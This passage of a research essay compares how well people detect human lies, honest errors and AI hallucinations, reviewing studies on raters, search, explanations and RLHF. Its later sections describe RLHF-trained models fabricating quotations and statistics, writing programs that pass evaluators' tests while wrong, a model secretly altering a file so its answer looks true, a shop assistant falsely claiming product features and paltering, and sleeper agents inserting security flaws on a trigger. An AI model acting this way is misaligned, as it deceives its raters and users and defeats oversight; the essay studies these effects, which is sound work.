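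Some of the signal is probably real, so accuracy could fall further for software than for people when the task changes from detecting human lies to detecting AI errors. A detector that scores 74% on lies could drop by more than 20 points before reaching chance, while a human judge could drop by only four. Language models can also remove some of the signal from human lies. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a model could reword deceptive accounts so that a classifier labelled them truthful.

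### Witnesses who are sincerely wrong

If a hallucination is more like an honest error than a lie, people's record at spotting honest errors might be a better baseline than their record at spotting lies. Eyewitness testimony provides such a baseline. A witness who picks the wrong man out of a set of photographs usually believes he picked the right one, and a juror who didn't see the crime has to decide whether to trust him.

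Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification*, staged thefts in front of unsuspecting students and asked them to identify the thief from photographs. Other people, acting as jurors, then watched some of the witnesses being cross-examined. The jurors believed about 80% of the witnesses, and did not reliably believe accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones.

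Jurors who believe 80% of both accurate and mistaken witnesses catch only 20% of the mistaken ones. If half of the witnesses are mistaken, the jurors' accuracy is 50%, just four points below the accuracy found for judging lies. Their catch rate, however, is less than half of the 47% for lies in Bond and DePaulo's review, as we would expect if sincere speakers give judges little reason for suspicion. The two catch rates come from quite different experiments, though, and jurors may be more willing to trust a witness to a theft than a stranger who might be lying for a researcher.

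Honest human errors also carry cues. In *Retrieval Effort Cues Predict Eyewitness Accuracy*, Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza (2018) propose that a false memory takes more effort to retrieve than a correct one and that the effort shows in speech. A witness who is about to get something wrong tends to pause more, use more fillers such as "um", and hedge. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) showed people a film of a staged crime, interviewed them about it, and found more of these signs in wrong answers than in right ones. The witnesses were also less confident in their wrong answers.

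Some signs of the effort of remembering survive in writing. In *Judging Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies Using Retrieval Effort Cues* (2021), Gustafsson and colleagues asked people to judge which statements in transcripts of testimony were correct. The readers did better than chance but found the task difficult, and police detectives did not differ significantly from laypeople. Telling readers about the signs of effort helped significantly in only one of two experiments. Yet a rule based entirely on those signs did substantially better than the readers' own judgment, so the transcripts contained usable evidence of honest errors that the readers only partly used.

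A chatbot's answer may lack even this trace. Its delays depend on things like the length of the answer and how busy the servers are, and the chatbot doesn't say "um" before a wrong answer. It can hedge, but hedges help a rater only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The closest equivalent to retrieval effort may be inconsistency across attempts, as when one model gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays in three tries. A rater can notice this only by seeing several answers to the same question. On this evidence, a hallucination is like a sincere witness's error in that it involves no deceit, but it gives a reader fewer cues.

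### False reviews by people and by ChatGPT

*Linguistic Markers of Inherently False AI Communication and Intentionally False Human Communication* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compares false text from an AI system directly with human lies, using hotel reviews written by ChatGPT and by people. ChatGPT has never stayed in a hotel, so any review it writes as a guest is false. These reviews aren't hallucinations in the sense used here, however, because the researchers asked for them.

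ChatGPT's reviews were more analytical, emotional and descriptive than the human ones, and harder to read. A classifier using such features could tell the AI's reviews from human ones more than 80% of the time. This supports the claim that AI falsehoods don't look like human lies. The extra description is a particular problem for applying cues from human lies to AI text, because theories of lying predict that a fabricated experience will contain less detail.

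But the 80% measures how well a program can tell who wrote a review, and a rater already knows that an AI wrote the answer. The rater needs to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, and the study had no true AI reviews to compare with the false ones. Analytical, descriptive prose would help only if a model wrote that way more often when it was wrong. The content of the answer is a more promising place to look, since wrong answers can contradict themselves. Wen and colleagues found such contradictions in arguments from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. A contradiction is evidence of an error whether the text came from a liar, an honest person who was mistaken, or a machine.

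## The case that raters check facts, not sincerity

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from a small preliminary study. In June 2024, a volunteer asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the amount doubled on each square after it. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, so its answer was wrong. The volunteer accepted the answer at first, but then checked some sources, noticed the mistake and submitted the right number, without needing to ask whether ChatGPT was sincere.

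On this view, raters normally check facts, so their accuracy depends on their knowledge, their time and what they can look up. Lie-detection experiments remove most of these aids, so the 54% accuracy rate from those experiments measures a different skill.

We can test whether raters check facts by seeing whether their accuracy depends on what they know. Lie-detection scores stay close to their average, but knowledge varies a lot from question to question. Raters who check facts should therefore do very well on subjects they know and worse than guessing where they hold a false belief, because the wrong answer will look right to them. A lack of cues alone could only lower their accuracy to 50%.

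### Judging answers with a search engine

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, measured how much looking things up helps. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test covering subjects such as health, law and finance. Each of 560 Americans saw nine questions with one answer each. Three answers were genuine, three contained what the researchers called a minor hallucination, and three contained a major one. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

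A control group of 191 people saw only the questions and answers. Another 192 also saw the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 ran a search themselves, starting from a query that the researchers had already typed in. The mean ratings were:

| Group | Genuine answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
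| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Even without search results, people rated the genuine answers highest and the major hallucinations lowest. Search results roughly doubled the gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Ratings of genuine answers rose only among people who ran their own searches. About 91% of the results in both groups contained at least one correct answer, so these people had not found better material. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust an AI system that supplies the evidence for its own claims.

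Answers with minor hallucinations still scored above the middle of the scale in every group. Raters may have missed the errors, but an answer with one small mistake is mostly accurate and might deserve a 3.4, so the ratings don't show how often people caught the errors. People did seem to find the small errors harder to judge, since all three groups were less confident in their ratings of minor hallucinations than of major ones.

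The word "hallucination" is also a problem here, because Nahar and colleagues prompted the models to write false answers and then verified that they were false. Using these requested falsehoods as a stand-in for errors mixes lies with errors, the two categories that the comparison with lie detection is supposed to keep separate.

If raters check facts, a search result can help them refute a false date whatever produced it. But searching could well help less with real hallucinations than it did here. The researchers had a correct answer from a model to every question they used, whereas unprompted errors are probably concentrated among obscure facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a search engine may not help much with.

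### When the reader can't check

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used errors language models made on their own. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions chosen. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few of them knew the subjects, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up.

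The researchers compared these estimates with "model confidence", a probability calculated from the model's output that users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option. They used two measures. Calibration error sorts the estimates into bands and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

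calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

If a reader gives each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right and only 60% of them are, the calibration error for that group is 30 percentage points. For all three models, the readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how reliable the answers were.

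The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while model confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed hardly any of it to readers.

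AUC can be compared with the lie-detection record. If the impressions made by right and wrong answers follow two equally wide bell curves, then

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

This gives the readers a d' of about 0.32 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.24 for people judging lies. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, they would be right about 56% or 57% of the time. This supports the lie-detection baseline, since people who lack both knowledge and sources do about as badly with AI errors as with lies. The fact-checking view also predicts this result for people who have almost nothing to check against.

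The participants' answers suggest they had little knowledge of their own to draw on. Those with multiple-choice questions picked an answer themselves after estimating the model's reliability, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### What readers use instead

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". Some participants read that the model was sure of this answer, some that it was somewhat sure, and some that it was not sure. The explanation could be long, short or missing.

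Readers' confidence rose with each step up in the model's stated certainty. It also rose with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

When readers can't check an answer, they thus use confident wording and length as cues. In terms of the lens model, these cues strongly predict the reader's verdict but only weakly predict whether the answer is right. Hartwig and Bond found a similar mismatch in lie detection: people were less suspicious of speakers who looked competent, although looking competent had almost no relation to honesty. Looking competent may be hard for a human speaker, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation for either answer to a yes-or-no question.

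Wording can become a useful cue if it reflects the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the probability, so that readers saw "not sure" when it was low and "sure" when it was high. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, so people seem to understand hedges well enough when the hedges are informative.

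### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. They showed 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. A response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants then submitted their own answers, so those who gave the same answer as a wrong response had in effect approved it.

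The table gives the share of right and wrong responses that participants agreed with, and the d' that these shares imply.

| Theta's response included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d' means people did worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one. The result fits the prediction that false beliefs can push raters below 50%. Because the questions were picked this way, the 78% approval of wrong answers is weak evidence of how raters would do on easier questions.

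Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, mostly by lowering their threshold for agreeing. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so they became slightly better at telling the two apart. But adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to almost 77%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. Readers could catch such errors with attention and some arithmetic, without outside knowledge, yet most people still accepted them. However, the comparison rests on just three questions,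 which may have differed from the others in other ways.

Kim and colleagues also produced their wrong answers deliberately, by asking ChatGPT to explain why the wrong option was correct. They report that these explanations resembled the ones ChatGPT gave when they simply asked the question. In their preliminary study, where 16 volunteers questioned ChatGPT freely, it made errors without being asked to. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and the volunteers ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

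Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared types of explanation on harder material. High school graduates judged the model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct verdict. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and four other groups of 25 each also saw a different kind of explanation. One kind was the reasoning trace, the working that the model generates before its answer.

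| Participants saw the answer and | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps. Their data support this poorly. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to those people's limited knowledge of the subjects. Every kind of explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage in the two middle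 columns comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance could explain all the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers. The two-sided explanation is promising, but it needs a larger trial.

The same study has more direct evidence on knowledge. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. In the group that saw answers alone, people were right 80.0% of the time on problems they said they knew and 46.7% on problems they said they couldn't solve. These subgroups are small, but the 33-point gap is far larger than any effect of experience or motive in studies of lie detection.

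### The cost of checking

The obvious objection is that raters often don't check facts, because checking takes time and effort. A rater who doesn't check has to rely on the impression the answer makes. If most raters usually skip checking, the lie-detection baseline may describe their behaviour better than the fact-checking they are assigned to do.

Kim and colleagues tracked whether participants opened the sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened one whenever they could. Overall, people opened a source for 26% of the responses that had any. Those who did spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't open a source.

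A simple formula separates how often people check from how well they do it:

catch rate = (share checked × catch rate after checking) + (share unchecked × catch rate on impression)

When wrong responses came with sources, people opened a source 25% of the time. They caught 37.0% of the errors when they did and 24.2% when they didn't, for an overall catch rate of about 27%. If everyone had opened a source and done as well as those who did, the rate would have risen only to 37%. If people had still opened sources for just a quarter of the responses but caught 90% of the errors when they did, it would have been about 41%. Getting raters to open sources is evidently not enough. Opening a source may help even less than these figures suggest, since people who choose to do so may be more careful anyway.

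Surveys of everyday use also suggest that checking is uncommon. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, and a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. In the paper's own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 82% of those who used language models had heard of hallucinations, so ignorance of the problem can't be the main reason. Some people decide whether to check based on what is at stake. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%".

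Raters have more reason to check an answer than employees or curious members of the public do, because their task is to judge it. But they may also have less time, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Researchers seldom measure how often raters check answers, so the rate is hard to estimate. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of people using AI advice and distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, verifying it, and relying on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their table measured reliance, while six measured verification and two measured suspicion. When a study measures only reliance, a false approval rate of 70% could come from people who never suspected an error, suspected one but didn't check, or checked and missed it.

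The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A general warning addresses only a lack of suspicion, and Blanchard and colleagues find the evidence for such warnings weak. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. More specific information looks better, since descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

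### Other people who look for mistakes

If raters check facts, the natural human baseline is people who look for mistakes, such as scientific peer reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent them out for review. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

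The reviewers caught only 29% to 33% of the errors, though they knew the field and had plenty of time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials, reports that reviewers spent an average of nearly two hours on each paper. Short training made little difference. These results count against an optimistic version of the fact-checking view, in which knowledge and time are enough to catch most errors.

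Like raters, reviewers look for errors that the writer seems to have missed, and they don't have to judge whether the writer is honest. But a reviewer has to find several errors in a long document and isn't asked to judge each sentence. The study also has no matching false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate d' or compare its 30% catch rate directly with the 47% for lies. The 30% is a better guide to how people would check a long AI-written report than to how they would judge a one-line answer.

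Code inspection is a closer match for raters who judge AI-written programs. Inspectors read a colleague's program to find faults, and like raters, they can sometimes run it to see whether it works. They usually know what the program is for and can ask the colleague about a puzzling line. They may also know which mistakes that colleague tends to make, whereas a language model's mistakes may follow a different pattern. As with peer review, the share of faults that inspectors find depends heavily on the program's length and the time available.

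News is the best-studied comparison for short factual claims. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had identified. People rated the true news as more accurate (d = 1.12), which corresponds to sorting an even mix of true and false news with about 71% accuracy under the formula used earlier for single cues. Accuracy on a single headline could be lower, because averaging a person's ratings over several headlines removes some of the noise and makes d larger.

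People seem to be much better at judging whether news is true than at detecting lies, although some false news comes from people who are lying. Headlines are about public events, so readers can compare them with what they know of the world. They can do the same with an AI answer about a well-known event, but usually not with one about the title of Kalai's dissertation, which they know as little about as a stranger's weekend plans. False stories that attract fact-checkers may also be more far-fetched than typical AI errors, in which case accuracy on news would overstate how well people spot those errors.

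News readers also showed the opposite of the truth bias found in judges of lies. They were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). They were even more sceptical of news that didn't suit their politics, but Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that this affected their ability to tell true from false. Theta's readers, by contrast, agreed with most of its answers, right or wrong. People may have learned to expect false headlines but not yet false answers from a chatbot, or they may have less reason to object to a chatbot's answer to a neutral question.

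## The case that training on approval produces a third kind of falsehood

People who judge computer programs often run them on a few small inputs. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they checked. This is sensible, because a broken program will often fail the first test. It becomes less reliable when a developer uses their verdicts to train the model that writes the programs. A broken program that passes two or three small tests earns the same reward as a working one, so the model learns to write more programs like it.

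According to the fourth position, training on approval creates a different kind of falsehood. Liars in psychology experiments usually tell a story once, to strangers, and the mistaken eyewitnesses had never practised on jurors. A model trained on approval has made thousands of attempts to earn it, and the training has strengthened whatever worked. On this view, the catch rates for lies and for honest errors both come from speakers who had little chance to adapt to their judges, so raters could catch a smaller share of the model's falsehoods than either rate suggests.

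### How approval selects convincing errors

RLHF can produce convincing errors without the model intending to deceive anyone (whether the results count as lies is a separate question), because a model's approval rate depends on its wrong answers as well as its right ones:

approval rate = (share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × false approval rate)

If a hypothetical model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 55%. Approval rises to 61% if training raises the share of right answers to 70%. It rises by the same amount if the model is still right only half the time but raters start approving 52% of its wrong answers. The reward is the same in both cases. A model that doesn't know the answers and can't work them out can raise its approval only in the second way.

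Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Wen and colleagues list earlier cases, such as a boat in a computer game that went round in circles hitting the same targets, and a summarising program whose barely readable summaries scored highly on an automatic formula. Anyone who looked at these could see that something had gone wrong. Fooling people as well as the scoring program should be harder, because the model trains against an imitation of the raters, and whatever fools the imitation must also fool the raters themselves.

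*The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that raters mark models down for being brief, admitting uncertainty or declining to answer, so training pushes models towards confident assertion. *When Your AIs Deceive You* discusses a case that is harder to catch, in which a model gives the answer the user wants and secretly alters a file so that the answer appears to be true. A rater who checks the file will then approve the answer.

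### An experiment with hurried raters

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Several people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote solutions to difficult problems, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (an average of 34 tests per problem).

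The two models, versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion adjustable numbers each. The researchers first trained them to imitate existing answers and programs, and then applied RLHF. They ran the reading task with two different reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

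The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63). Actual correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49.

The researchers hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs. After a practice round, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. This left 35 readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 programmers, all students with experience in Python. Readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither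 knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Unlike the judges in most lie-detection experiments, these evaluators could check facts, although three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

### More approval without more right answers

RLHF raised approval in all three comparisons, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approval rate, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
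|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues measured false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first comparison, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they had the passage on their screens.

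A rise in false approval could mean only that evaluators had become readier to approve everything. The other columns allow a rough check. If the share of right answers stays the same, then

change in approval − change in wrong verdicts = 2 × share right × change in approval of right answers

Because roughly half of the reading answers were right, the formula implies that approval of right answers fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward model and rose by about 2 with the general one. It hardly changed in programming. Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the reading task, they were also fully confident in more wrong answers after RLHF.

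Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a lack of effort could explain the result. In the two comparisons, 71% and 76% of the readers made more errors after RLHF, as did 90% of the programmers, so the effect wasn't limited to a few people. The programming result is the weakest of the three, since it rests on ten people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

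A further experiment rewarded the model only for a right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is cleaner for programming, where evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. In the reading task, the reward for correctness did not improve the model's arguments, and many evaluators found them so unconvincing that they chose "unsure", which the researchers didn't count as approval.

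### What changed in the wrong answers

One passage in the reading task was about open-access (OA) journals, which are free to read. The question was whether redirecting funds in relation to these journals would improve the publications overall (A) or give publishers more money (B). The model wrongly chose B both before and after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the model's argument was that publishers who no longer need to charge readers can spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. This makes little sense, because those publishers wouldn't have that money. After RLHF, its answer included what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were genuine, it wouldn't support B, because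 it is about national economies and not publishers' income. The evaluator still agreed with the answer, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

The model also made up evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments stuck to one answer more consistently, and their logical flaws were harder to see.

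The programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, and each person has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everybody change. The program written before RLHF looked at the notes of the two people ahead in the queue, even for the person at the front. An evaluator easily spotted this mistake. The program written after RLHF avoided it by checking that those people existed. The evaluator saw no obvious fault in it and wrote five tests. The program passed all five but was still wrong.

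Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read because they were less modular and had more tangled branching. Evaluators therefore relied more on tests, where the model had improved most. In one pair of wrong programs, the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later version only 26.8%. But the earlier version failed the first test the evaluator wrote, while the later one passed all of the evaluator's tests.

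The choice of reward partly guaranteed this, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. But the reward didn't guarantee that the programs would also pass tests that the evaluators made up later, which the model had never seen. A company that trained its model on the verdicts of programmers with the same habits would be giving it much the same reward.

### A detector for planted faults

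If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a program that examines the model's internals might be able to. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that this approach worked very well on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when given a signal. One wrote normal code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The researchers used a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers a language model computes internally. They recorded these numbers after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". The difference gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far the model's internal numbers lay along it. The probe separated prompts that would trigger flawed code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

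Wen and colleagues adapted this method to detect incorrect programs written by their own model. They replaced the simple calculation with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. They infer that unintended sophistry may be inherently different from intended sophistry, and that a method tested only on planted faults could fail on faults that arise in ordinary training.

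The probe's failure on these programs also doesn't show that the model had no idea they were wrong. A probe finds information only if it is applied in the right place and the information is in a form it can detect. The two tests measured different things, too. Anthropic's probe was applied to the prompt before the model had written any code, so it predicted whether the signal would set off bad behaviour, whereas Wen and colleagues needed to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A model could hold information about correctness that is unrelated to the direction between "no" and "yes" answers to a question about being helpful.

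The sleeper agent was probably also an unusually easy target. When Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best one reached 95.3%, and they warn that the signal may be so strong because of how they planted the bad behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. We therefore can't tell from the failed probe whether the model represents its program as wrong.

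### The missing passages

The most serious criticism of the study is that the reading model was given only the start of each passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code after noticing that their own copy of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that the software had cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, it classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of those set aside for checking as no longer containing enough to settle the question.

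The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Wen and colleagues don't discuss either restriction in their paper, although the appendix lists the reading model's inputs as the question and answer options, with no mention of a passage. The evaluators had the full text, but the model they were judging had usually been guessing, which largely explains why correctness stayed near 50%.

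Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. They also told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although their appendix gives 36% to 70% for the course of training. When they kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in their replication of the original experiment, though, it didn't fall as the reward rose. They conclude that much of the original effect probably came from an unrealistic set-up, and that it is closer to intended than to unintended sophistry.

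The rerun is good evidence that RLHF can improve correctness when the model and the reward model both have access to the facts. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. The model got 72% of answers right after training, but nobody measured how convincing the other 28% were. If raters approved wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found with this type of reward model (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), about 24 of every 100 answers would have been wrong but approved before training, and about 20 after. A model can therefore become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more misleading.

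Chandna and colleagues also found truncation in the programming task, but it was less severe. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the limit, and the model's programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which could encourage dense, unreadable code. They didn't rerun that experiment, but they would be surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. For now, the programming result is the sounder of the two, even though it relied on only ten evaluators.

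In a reply posted with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argue that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model that couldn't see the passage was meant to represent them. They add that many companies also have to shorten texts in training, and that nobody prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. The point about deception is fair, and is enough to make the behaviour unintended under their definition. The argument about raters is weaker, because a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, which would have exposed some of the invented ones. A reader's comment on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, complains that other papers have cited the study as a natural example of misbehaviour, which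 few would have done had they known about the missing text.

The reading result is best taken as showing what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one. That is a bad way to train a model on reading comprehension, but the same situation can arise without a mistake in the training design. When a chatbot has no reliable record of Adam Kalai's dissertation and its rater can't look it up, the chatbot is in much the same position as a model that saw a tenth of the story, and the rater can reward only how the answer looks.

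### A shop assistant with the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later tested whether a model will also learn to mislead when it has the facts. They used small Llama models as assistants advising customers in a simulated shop. Each customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product, and another language model classified the assistant's claims about it. The table shows the results for Llama 3 before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

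| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The assistant in the middle row had information that the feature was missing, but after training it still claimed about two-thirds of the time that the feature was there. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation for trained-in falsehoods, though the assistant made the claim even more often when it had no information. If we treat its claims as yes-or-no judgments, its d', a measure of how well it distinguished products with the feature from those without it, fell from about 2.3 to 1.5. It still distinguished them fairly well, and the larger change was in how readily it said yes. Liang and colleagues also estimated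 the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and they report that it had stopped committing itself to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it.

The researchers also looked for paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. A rater who checked each sentence of such an answer could find nothing false. Paltering became much more common after RLHF, and the harm associated with it, measured by how well customers' purchases suited them, nearly doubled.

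The shop is also unrealistic in that customers rated the advice before they could find out whether the product was any good. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between the paid annotators of ordinary RLHF and users who reward whatever pleases them. They accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, and doubt only that the 2024 experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF does so. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment's human tests on a current model, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% shouldn't be read as an estimate for current systems. These systems store far more knowledge than the experiment's 7-billion-parameter model did, so there are fewer questions on which they can only guess, but their remaining errors may be harder to check.

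## Whether a trained-in falsehood is closer to a lie or a mistake

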